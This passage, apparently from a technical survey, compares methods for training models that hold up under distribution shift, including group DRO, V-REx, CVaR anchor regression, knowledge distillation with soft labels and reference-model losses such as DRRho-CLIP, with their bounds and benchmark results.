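They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. For Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words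 such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard training | 41.1% | 41.1% |
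| CelebA, strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard training | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, both methods fitted almost every training example. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, as were the average and the maximum over groups, so there was almost no difference for group DRO to even out. The groups differed only on new data. This argument doesn't explain the Waterbirds result, where group DRO was 17 points ahead even though both models had perfect training accuracy. The group weights may have mattered earlier in training, before the losses approached zero.

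Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the models from fitting everything, either by ending training early or by using a penalty on large weights that was up to 10,000 times its usual strength. A model that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and under ERM these came disproportionately from the small groups. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty greatly reduced the worst group's training accuracy under ERM, to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Test accuracy followed the same pattern. For MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

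The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is the most that accuracy can fall if only the groups' shares change. On CelebA, this gap was 53.7 points for ERM under standard training and 6.8 points for group DRO with the strong penalty. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, only 1.3 points lower than ERM's.

Small groups also overfit more. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

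A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After separate tuning, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 83.3%, 47.8% and 88.9% respectively. Equal sampling achieved more than four fifths of group DRO's gain over ERM on these two image datasets. But on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO adjusts its weights to how hard each group turns out to be, whereas equal sampling adjusts only for group size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) links the success of group DRO to strong regularisation and correct group labels.

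### V-REx and extrapolated mixtures

A new environment may differ from the training environments in the same way that they differ from one another, but by much more. No mixture of the training environments then resembles it. V-REx, one of the methods in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, is meant for this case. With $m$ training environments, it minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

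Its best-known test is Colored MNIST, a noisier version of the earlier task of sorting coloured digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape is right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data.

A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in training, while one that uses only shape has 25% in both environments. ERM favours colour because its average error is 15%. Group DRO also favours colour, because its worst error is 20%. Every mixture of the two environments has a colour agreement between 80% and 90%, so the test data lie outside group DRO's uncertainty set. But if the two labels are equally common, the test distribution is an extrapolated mixture, whose weights add up to 1 although one of them is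 negative:

$$P_{10}=8\,P_{80}-7\,P_{90}.$$

Risks combine as distributions do, so the colour classifier has a test error of $8\times 0.20-7\times 0.10=0.90$ and the shape classifier has a test error of $8\times 0.25-7\times 0.25=0.25$. Extrapolation multiplies any difference between the environments' risks, so it does not affect a model whose risks are equal.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, express this as a worst case. They consider all environment weights that add up to 1 and lie within a chi-square distance $r$ of equal weights. If the weights can be negative enough, the highest weighted risk is exactly

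$$\bar R+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the environments' risks. This is the bound for a fixed model again, with environments in place of examples and without the condition that no frequency can be negative. For the colour classifier, the average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The test data correspond to $\sqrt r=15$, which gives 0.90 as before. Xie and colleagues propose penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the penalty's coefficient is then $\sqrt r$, the distance over which the model should extrapolate. Some extrapolated mixtures would give certain examples negative probabilities. No real dataset can look like that, so part of the protection may be against impossible shifts.

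On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for group DRO. A model trained on uncoloured digits reached 73.0%. However, researchers had tuned the V-REx settings on the test data. On DomainBed's version of the task, V-REx reached 52.1% and ERM 52.0% when the settings were chosen using only the training environments (DomainBed is a benchmark suite covered in a later section). A later comparison that chose settings using data from the test environment found 67.0% for V-REx and 57.8% for ERM. Colour predicts the label well in both training environments, so choosing settings on validation data from those environments favours a weak penalty.

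### Other statistics to penalise

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, penalise variance within groups instead of between them. Each of their groups contains images of the same object with the same label, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. Differences in the model's output within a group then reflect lighting, image quality and other aspects of style that may change in deployment. For small changes in style of size $\xi$, measured relative to the natural variation in style, they prove that the worst-case risk is approximately

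$$R_P+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sd}(\ell\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\mathrm{ID}$ identifies the object. In one experiment, a network had to detect glasses, and the training photographs of people with glasses had lower image quality. When the test data reversed this pattern, a penalty on the variance of the network's output reduced the error rate from 65% to 28%. Without the reversal, it raised the error rate from 2% to 13%. In a similar experiment on recognising gender, they also tried penalising the output's overall variance or its variance within each class. Neither reduced the error on the shifted test data, so the benefit depended on grouping images of the same person.

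Fishr, by Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), compares gradients across environments. For each model parameter, it computes the variance of the loss gradient across the examples of an environment. If $v_e$ is the list of these variances for environment $e$ and $\bar v$ is their average over the $m$ environments, the penalty is

$$\frac1m\sum_{e}\|v_e-\bar v\|^2.$$

Fishr makes gradient variances similar across environments but not necessarily low. It is related to V-REx because a higher loss usually comes with larger gradients. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for the constant term in the network's final layer, matching gradient variances amounts to matching the environments' mean squared errors. In a comparison on Colored MNIST, Fishr reached 71.2% with settings tuned for another method, while V-REx reached 67.2%. Fishr's average accuracy on DomainBed was 2.1 points above ERM's, but without Colored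 MNIST the lead was only about 0.6 points, even with settings chosen on data from the test environments.

Quantile risk minimisation treats each environment as a random draw from a wider population. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) minimise the $\alpha$-quantile of a model's risk, the level that its risk stays below in a fraction $\alpha$ of environments. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median environment and $\alpha=1$ the worst. Their algorithm fits a smooth curve to the training environments' risks, so the estimated distribution extends beyond the highest risk seen in training. If risks are normally distributed across environments, the 95% quantile is the average plus 1.64 standard deviations, so minimising it again penalises between-environment spread. The guarantee depends on new environments coming from the same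 population as the training ones. The colour classifier's risk on the Colored MNIST test set would be 15 standard deviations from the average of a normal distribution fitted to its two training risks.

### Separating shift from noise

An environment's risk can also be high because its labels are noisy, and V-REx does not distinguish this from underfitting. If 5% of the labels are wrong at one hospital and 20% at another, V-REx can make the error rates equal only by doing worse at the first. It performed poorly in simulated tests where noise differed between environments. Group DRO does not reward raising the lower risk, but it can put nearly all its weight on the noisy hospital, where there may be little left to learn.

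Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, separates the two causes. For a model with parameters $b$ and squared error, the risk in environment $e$ is

$$R_e(b)=\mu_e(b)^2+\sigma_e^2(b),$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average of the signed errors and $\sigma_e^2$ is their variance around that average. A shift makes predictions in an environment systematically too high or too low, which increases $\mu_e^2$, while noise increases $\sigma_e^2$. Anchor regression, an earlier method, multiplies the average of $\mu_e^2$ by a factor $\gamma$ and leaves the noise term alone. Londschien replaces that average with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$. If $w_e$ is the share of environment $e$ in the data, the new objective is

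$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big).$$

This change matters when large shifts are rare. In one of Londschien's examples, 90% of the data come from environments that shift by 1 either way along one axis, and the other 10% come from environments that shift by 3 along a perpendicular axis. The average squared shift is 0.9 along both axes, so anchor regression protects equally along both. It needs $\gamma=10$ to cover the rare shifts, but then it also protects against shifts of 3 along the first axis, where no environment moved by more than 1, and this reduces accuracy on the common environments. CVaR anchor regression with $\alpha=0.1$ covers the rare shifts with $\gamma=1$.

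Londschien proves that, for linear models, the objective equals the worst-case risk over a specific set of shifts. When $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest environment's share, this set contains every training shift, its opposite and everything between them. The guarantee assumes that noise stays at its training average, so it does not bound the risk in an unusually noisy environment. In a second simulated example, with one noisy environment, applying CVaR directly to the environments' total risks did worse than ordinary anchor regression because it gave that environment too much weight.

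The test on real data used New York taxi fares. Londschien trained models on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested them on about 203,000 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Reducing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together lowered the average risk in the worst tenth of zones and left the overall average about the same. This held for linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks, although the theorem covers only the linear case. The comparison matched models by their average risk in April, so it shows a better trade-off but not that a developer could have found the right settings in July. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, ordinary anchor regression can achieve the same risk with less sampling error.

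### Which groups, and how many

These methods need groups that reflect the coming change, as well as comparable noise levels or a way to separate noise from shift. If model H's hospital grouped its patients by age, the groups would have equal risks and group DRO would have nothing to correct, even if hard cases later became more common at every age. However, in supplementary experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could keep worst-group accuracy high with imperfectly specified groups.

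The number of environments limits which shifts a method can learn about. Two were enough for Colored MNIST because only the relationship between colour and label varied. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* includes a theorem on when equal risks identify the true causes of an outcome in a linear model. The theorem requires three distinct interventions on each input, so a model with ten inputs could need 30 environments. For quantile risk minimisation, Eastwood and colleagues show that more examples per environment improve the estimate of each environment's risk, but only more environments improve the estimate of how often a given risk will occur. With ten environments, an estimate of the 95% quantile depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

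Each group also needs enough data. The estimated squared shift of an environment with $n_e$ examples is, on average, $\sigma_e^2/n_e$ larger than the true one. With a noise variance of 1 and ten examples, this adds 0.1 even if there is no shift, so a method that concentrates on the worst environments may select small ones by mistake. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports a related problem in group DRO on small sets of medical scans, where one group had only five training examples. With large steps, the weights could collapse onto a single hard group. A penalty on the weights' KL divergence from equal weights prevented this. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also includes a parameter that controls how far the weights can move from equal.

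Sometimes the data have no group labels. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create artificial environments by reweighting a single dataset according to the model's predictions. If a model of house prices makes larger errors when it predicts a high price, its risk rises in any environment with more high predictions. A model has equal risk in all such environments only if its average squared error is the same at every predicted value, so Yang and colleagues penalise departures from this. The penalty protects against shifts in the mix of predictions but not against every change in the inputs. Identifying the causal relationship requires further assumptions, including that the noise does not depend on the value the causal relationship predicts. House prices may well violate this, since expensive houses can be harder to price even for the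 best possible model.

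## Training signals with less noise: soft labels and reference models

The methods in the last two sections reweight examples but take their labels as given. A developer can also reduce the noise in the labels by training on probabilities instead of labels sampled from them. Comparing the model's loss on each example with an existing model's loss on the same example can also give a steadier signal.

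### Probabilities in place of drawn labels

Take the blurred picture from the first section, which is a dog with probability 0.7, and a model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. Its log loss is $-\ln 0.8=0.223$ if the label is "dog" and $-\ln 0.2=1.609$ if it is "not dog". With a drawn label, the picture's loss therefore has

$$\text{mean}=0.7\times 0.223+0.3\times 1.609=0.639,\qquad \text{variance}=0.7\times 0.3\times(1.609-0.223)^2=0.404.$$

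A soft label with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 weights the two losses by those numbers and gives 0.639 every time. The mean is the same and the variance is zero.

Over many inputs, the variance of the loss of a model $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(Y,f(X))\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid X)\big].$$

Part of the variance in the loss arises because some inputs are harder than others, and the rest because labels are drawn at random. Exact soft labels remove only the second part. Menon and colleagues combine this with Maurer and Pontil's bound, whose margin shrinks as the variance falls. In their simulation with known probabilities, a linear classifier trained on soft labels was noticeably more accurate than one trained on drawn labels when examples were few. The advantage faded with more data, because averaging over many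 drawn labels also removes the noise.

The soft label changes what the model learns from, but not how it performs on real pictures. Over many pictures with this blur, the model's loss still has a variance of 0.404. The bound on a fixed model's degradation uses this variance.

### When the teacher is wrong

The true probabilities are rarely known. In knowledge distillation, one model, the student, learns from probabilities that another model, the teacher, has estimated. Write $p^*(x)$ for the true label probabilities, $p_t(x)$ for the teacher's, and $\ell(f(x))$ for the list of losses that the student $f$ would have under each possible label. For a fixed student and $N$ examples that the teacher did not train on, Menon and colleagues prove that the distilled objective $\tilde R_N$ satisfies

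$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R_N(f)-R_P(f))^2\big]\le\frac1N\mathrm{Var}_P\big(p_t(X)^\top\ell(f(X))\big)+C\;\mathbb{E}_P\|p_t(X)-p^*(X)\|^2,$$

where $C$ depends on the range of the loss. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

Suppose the teacher always gives the blurred picture a 0.75 probability of being "dog", when the true probability is 0.7. Its squared error is $0.05^2=0.0025$. If we instead estimate the probability by the share of "dog" among $n$ independently drawn labels for the same picture, the expected squared error is $0.21/n$. This is larger than the teacher's error until $n$ reaches 84, where the two are equal, and smaller after that.

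The teacher's error has its own bias and variance, since a simple teacher misses real patterns and a complex one changes with its training sample. Menon and colleagues trained decision trees of depth 4 to 8 as teachers on 5,000 examples from a checkerboard pattern. The depth-6 teacher gave the most accurate probabilities and produced the best student.

The quality of the teacher's probabilities can matter more than its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, deeper teacher networks were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a simulation, Menon and colleagues distorted the teacher's probabilities without changing any of its decisions, and the student's accuracy fell. However, when they softened a teacher's overconfident probabilities by varying degrees, the setting that gave the probabilities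 the lowest squared error was not quite the one that produced the best student.

Label noise also makes gradients noisy. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) shows that, for linear and deep linear models, distillation reduces this noise but may not eliminate it. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) explains when the benefit ends. Labels sampled from the class probabilities give noisy gradients even at the best parameters, so the student keeps moving around the optimum. If the student instead trains on the exact probabilities and can represent them, every example's gradient is zero at the optimum and training settles. Errors in the teacher's probabilities make the student move around the optimum again, and the teacher stops helping once these errors add more gradient noise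 than sampled labels would.

Morad and colleagues compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones across 12 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100. Bayesian teachers average predictions over many plausible parameter values, which usually gives better probabilities. Their students were more accurate in all 12 pairs, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. In the pair with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher itself was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

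### Soft labels when the data change

All these results concern new examples from the source. For the target, the second term of the bound becomes $\mathbb{E}_Q\|p_t-p_Q^*\|^2$, where $p_Q^*$ are the label probabilities under the target. This term is small only if the relation between input and label stays about the same and the teacher is accurate on the inputs that become common. If no input becomes more than $B$ times as common, the teacher's squared error can grow by at most a factor of $B$. A teacher with a squared error of 0.001 on the source could have one of 0.05 after a group grows from 1% to 50% of the data.

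Even with a perfect teacher, training still minimises the source risk. This also minimises the target risk if the student can reproduce the true probabilities on every input and the source covers the target's inputs. A student too simple to reproduce those probabilities will sacrifice accuracy on inputs that are rare in the source to fit the common ones better.

*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) proves a variance bound for each class separately, which is useful when only the class proportions change. The bound controls how well the training data estimate each class's risk, but it does not make the risks equal.

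Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of soft labels under distribution shift in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected about 51 human judgements for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained eight kinds of network, either on the share of judgements each class received or on single labels. They then tested the networks on datasets increasingly different from the training data. In the most distant, ImageNet-Far, zebras are labelled as horses and gazelles as deer.

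| Average over eight networks | Single labels | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Log loss on CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Log loss on ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy fell by 33.1 points with soft labels and by 34.1 with single labels, so the networks trained on soft labels degraded slightly less. However, soft labels removed about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on ImageNet-Far, so their relative benefit did not grow with the shift. The difference in log loss is much larger, partly because the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong. This is a favourable case for soft labels, because people's uncertainty about what a picture shows probably changes little between these datasets.

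*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) trained student networks by distillation from a teacher model and tested them on data from unseen domains. On PACS, where a classifier has to recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, distillation raised a small network's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.1%. On two similar datasets it raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 12.9%. The teacher scored 11.9%, so it too had learned to rely on colour and could not provide a better training signal.

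*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites this benchmark as evidence that all distillation methods degrade substantially. The gains are compatible with this, since a distilled student can lose a lot of accuracy under a shift and still beat one trained without a teacher. The gains may also come from features the larger network learned rather than from less noisy labels. A stronger teacher did not help here either. On PACS, a teacher with 83.3% accuracy produced a student with 78.8%, while one with 82.6% produced the student with 81.1%.

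### Subtracting a reference model's loss

The bound of Duchi and Namkoong is tight when the best model has a low loss variance, which a developer can't arrange if some examples are inherently hard. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, get around this by measuring every loss relative to that of a trained reference model $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their method, DRRho, minimises

$$F(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\;\chi^2(Q\|\hat P_n)\le 2\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,Z)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)\big].$$

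The reference's loss does not depend on $\theta$, so subtracting it would make no difference under ERM. Under DRO it changes which examples get extra weight. If losses have a range of $M$ and $\rho$ is large enough for the complexity of the model family, the trained model $\tilde\theta$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_P(\tilde\theta)\le\inf_\theta\left\{R_P(\theta)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\ell(\theta,Z)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)\big)}\right\}+\frac{(50\rho/3+4)M}{n}.$$

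Wei and colleagues print this without the factor 2 before the root, but the theorem from which they derive it has that factor.

The variance of the difference between the two losses depends on how closely they move together. If their standard deviations are $s$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and their correlation is $c$, the variance is $s^2+s_{\mathrm{ref}}^2-2c\,s\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If both standard deviations are 0.40, the variance without a reference is 0.16.

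| Correlation | Variance of the difference | Compared with no reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | Twice as large |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | The same |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | One fifth |
| 0.99 | 0.0032 | One fiftieth |

A reference that finds different examples hard makes the bound worse.

If the reference belongs to the model family, the candidates in the bound include $\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for which the variance term is zero. The trained model's risk therefore exceeds the reference's by at most a term of order $1/n$. A reference trained by ERM on $m$ examples typically has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt m$. Wei and colleagues conclude that DRRho needs only about $\sqrt m$ examples to reach the same level, or about 1,000 if the reference used a million.

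The constants make this much less impressive. Even for a family of the lowest complexity, with losses between 0 and 1 and an unspecified constant in the theorem set to 1, the last term is about 3 at $n=1{,}000$. One can also match a reference from the same family simply by deploying it, without collecting new data. The corollary is better read as a safeguard against doing much worse than the reference. A guarantee of doing better has to come from the variance term, when the reference's losses closely track those of the best model.

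### DRRho-CLIP

Wei and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP, a kind of model trained on pairs of images and captions. It learns to turn images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. It can then classify a picture "zero-shot", without training on labelled examples for that task, by choosing the class description whose list is most similar to the picture's.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. The loss for a wrong text is $\ell_{ij}=s_{ij}-s_{ii}$, which is high if the wrong text seems to fit better than the right one. DRRho-CLIP combines these losses for each image as

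$$\tau\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\exp\frac{\ell_{ij}(\theta)-\ell_{ij}(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\tau}\right),$$

and does the same for each text. This is DRO with a KL penalty, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the largest differences. A wrong caption gets a high weight if the new model confuses it with the right one and the reference does not. The uncertainty set therefore reweights the wrong captions for each image, and does not protect against a change in the mix of images.

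The reference model was OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The new model was trained on 192 million other pairs and splits images into smaller patches. OpenCLIP and FastCLIP train such models without a reference.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 63.32% | 52.27 |
| OpenCLIP, published model | 67.8% | not given |
| OpenCLIP, rerun by Wei and colleagues | 66.94% | 54.58 |
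| FastCLIP | 67.37% | 54.69 |
| DRRho-CLIP | 68.84% | 55.20 |

All the models except the reference used the same 192 million pairs. The published OpenCLIP model used larger batches, so the rerun and FastCLIP are closer comparisons. DRRho-CLIP scored 1.9 points higher than the rerun and 1.5 points higher than FastCLIP. With much stronger references, whose accuracies were 76.2% and 81.4%, it reached 69.2% and 68.7% respectively. As with teacher models, a more accurate reference did not always produce a better model.

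In smaller experiments with about 9 and 12 million pairs, DRRho-CLIP did about as well with half of the data as FastCLIP did with all of it. This reduces only the data needed to train the new model, since the reference model had already been trained on 400 million pairs. A more informative experiment used a weaker reference model, trained on 9 million of the 12 million pairs. DRRho-CLIP trained on 9 million pairs still did better than FastCLIP trained on all 12 million.

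Wei and colleagues also measured the variance that should fall under their theory. Across 200,000 training pairs, the variance of the pairwise losses for images was 0.00726 under FastCLIP, while the variance of the loss differences under DRRho-CLIP was 0.00449, or 38% lower. For texts it was 42% lower. This confirms that the subtraction makes the training signal less variable, but DRRho-CLIP's own losses could still vary as much as FastCLIP's.

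The DRRho-CLIP paper reports no separate scores for shifted versions of ImageNet. The nearest substitute is the average over 38 zero-shot classification and retrieval tasks, where DRRho-CLIP led the OpenCLIP rerun by only 0.6 points. The experiments do not compare a source score with a target score, so they cannot show whether DRRho-CLIP degrades less under distribution shift.

### Noise that no model can remove

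A common objection to DRO is that it gives high weight to examples nobody can learn. Suppose a mislabelled picture has a loss of 3.0 and an unusual but clear one has a loss of 1.5. DRO puts more weight on the mislabelled picture. If a good reference model has losses of 3.0 and 0.2 on the same pictures, the differences are 0 and 1.3, so DRRho favours the unusual picture, from which the model can still learn. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduced this difference as a rule for selecting training examples. It trains the reference model on separate data, because a reference that had memorised the wrong label would have a low loss on the mislabelled picture.

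The same problem arises with whole distributions. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the worst-case regret,

$$\min_\theta\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\big[R_Q(\theta)-J_Q\big],$$

where $J_Q$ is again the lowest risk that any available model can reach on $Q$. In their example, a model predicts a number under squared error and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. Under the first distribution the number is always 0.1, and under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

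| Prediction | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6. It gains 0.03 on the noisy distribution, where no prediction does well, and gives up 0.21 on the easy one.

Regret is also easier to estimate. Two models' losses on the same example share much of their noise, which cancels in the difference. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, for a finite set of shifts that make no example more than $B$ times as common, their method's worst regret is within order $B/\sqrt n$ of the lowest achievable. With squared error and a convex model family, the worst regret is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable, plus a term of order $B/n$. Even in that case, the worst-case risk under DRO can approach its optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. To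 compute regret, their method first trains a separate model for each distribution in the set. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes this approach as centring the DRO objective on those models' losses.

Minimising regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with risks of 0, 0.50 and slightly over 0.50 on one distribution, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 on another. Minimising regret selects the second model, because the third has slightly more regret on the first distribution. DRO selects the third, which they consider arguably the right choice. Regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model, which is useless on the second distribution but has a much lower risk on the first than either of the others.

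### A reference that works on the target

Like the bound of Duchi and Namkoong, DRRho's theorem concerns the source risk, so protection against a lasting shift again needs a fixed radius. As in the comparison of models D and E, the covariance identity applies to the difference of two losses. For any shift of chi-square size $r$, it gives

$$\big|(R_Q-R_P)(\theta)-(R_Q-R_P)(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big|\le\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\ell(\theta,Z)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)\big)}.$$

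If the difference has low variance, the new model degrades about as much as its reference, even when the reference degrades badly. With the correlation of 0.9 from the table and a root chi-square of 1/3, their degradations differ by at most 0.06.

The regret on the target splits in a similar way:

$$R_Q(\theta)-J_Q=\big[R_Q(\theta)-R_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\big[R_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})-J_Q\big].$$

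DRRho controls only the first bracket. This bracket becomes the worst-case regret if the reference is the best available model on every distribution in the set. Otherwise, the total also includes the reference's own regret. In Colored MNIST, a reference that relies on colour has a large regret when the colours reverse, and keeping the trained model close to it doesn't protect against the reversal.

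Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, tested a subtraction of this kind on a real shift. They trained language models on a mixture of news and Yelp restaurant reviews, and tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, where lower is better. A model trained only on the reviews scored 32. Adding news until reviews made up a tenth of the training data raised perplexity to 43.

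The method sorts the sentences into ten topics and minimises CVaR over topics. From each topic's loss it subtracts the loss of a simple baseline, which predicts each word from the one before it. This lowered the perplexity by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding the news. On hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by about 4 points.

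A version trained without the subtraction became less robust than the full method as the share of reviews in the training data fell, because news is inherently harder to predict and took up nearly all of the training. The crude baseline was good enough because it only had to get the differences in difficulty between topics roughly right. Grouping by topic mattered even more. Without it, the perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst group could consist entirely of garbled sentences, unlike any text the model would be used on.

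## Models that vary less from one training run to the next

When the training signal is noisy, each training run gives a somewhat different model. Statisticians usually mean this variance between runs when they call a method high-variance. Unlike the loss variance of a fixed model, it adds directly to the average target risk, and it can be much larger on the target than on the source.

### Bias and variance on the target

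Let $f(x)$ be the prediction from one training run and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over many runs, each with a new source sample and a new seed. Let $f_Q(x)$ be the average label for input $x$ under the target. For squared error, the target risk averaged over runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_Q]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[(Y-f_Q(X))^2]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar f(X)-f_Q(X))^2]}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{Var}(f(X))]}_{\text{training-run variance}}.$$

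If only the input distribution shifts, all three quantities stay the same at each input, and only the frequency of each input changes. The last term grows if the target contains more of the inputs on which runs disagree. These tend to be inputs with few similar examples in the source, where many different predictions fit the data equally well.

Suppose a linear model predicts a building's energy use from the number of occupants and the outdoor temperature, both measured as departures from their averages. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a variance of 1. Occupancy has a variance of 1 in both source and target. The source data come from a season of steady weather, so temperature has a variance of only 0.01 there, compared with 1 in the target. Large temperature departures that are rare in the source are therefore common in the target.

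Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give an exact formula for such cases. With $n$ examples, $p$ independent inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess risk of least squares is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-p-1}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{v_i^Q}{v_i^P},$$

where $v_i^P$ and $v_i^Q$ are the variances of input $i$ under source and target. With 103 examples, this is $(1+1)/100=0.02$ on the source and $(1+100)/100=1.01$ on the target. The model is correctly specified, so it has no bias and the whole increase is training-run variance.

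Almost all of the excess risk on the target comes from the temperature coefficient, which has a standard deviation of 1 between training samples. An error of 1 in that coefficient raises the target risk by 1 but the source risk by only 0.01, so an ordinary test would hardly detect it. With 10,003 source examples, the excess risk on the target would be only about 0.01. The developer could also drop temperature from the model, which removes nearly all the variance but adds bias. The excess risk on the target then falls to about 0.26 if the true coefficient is 0.5, but rises to about 4.01 if it is 2.

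The variance theorems of DRO concern how losses vary across examples, so they do not cover this mechanism, which depends on how models vary across training runs. In the energy example, the target's temperature variance is more than twice the source's, so the chi-square divergence is infinite and the bound for a fixed model gives no finite limit.

If training returns model B every time, the training-run variance is zero but the loss variance is high. Training runs can also produce different models that each have zero loss variance. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, and each run gives a model that predicts either 0.3 everywhere or −0.3 everywhere, with equal probability. Each model has a squared error of 0.09 on every example, so its loss variance is zero. The training-run variance is 0.09, and averaging the predictions of many runs would remove nearly all of the error.

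### Equally accurate runs that diverge under a shift

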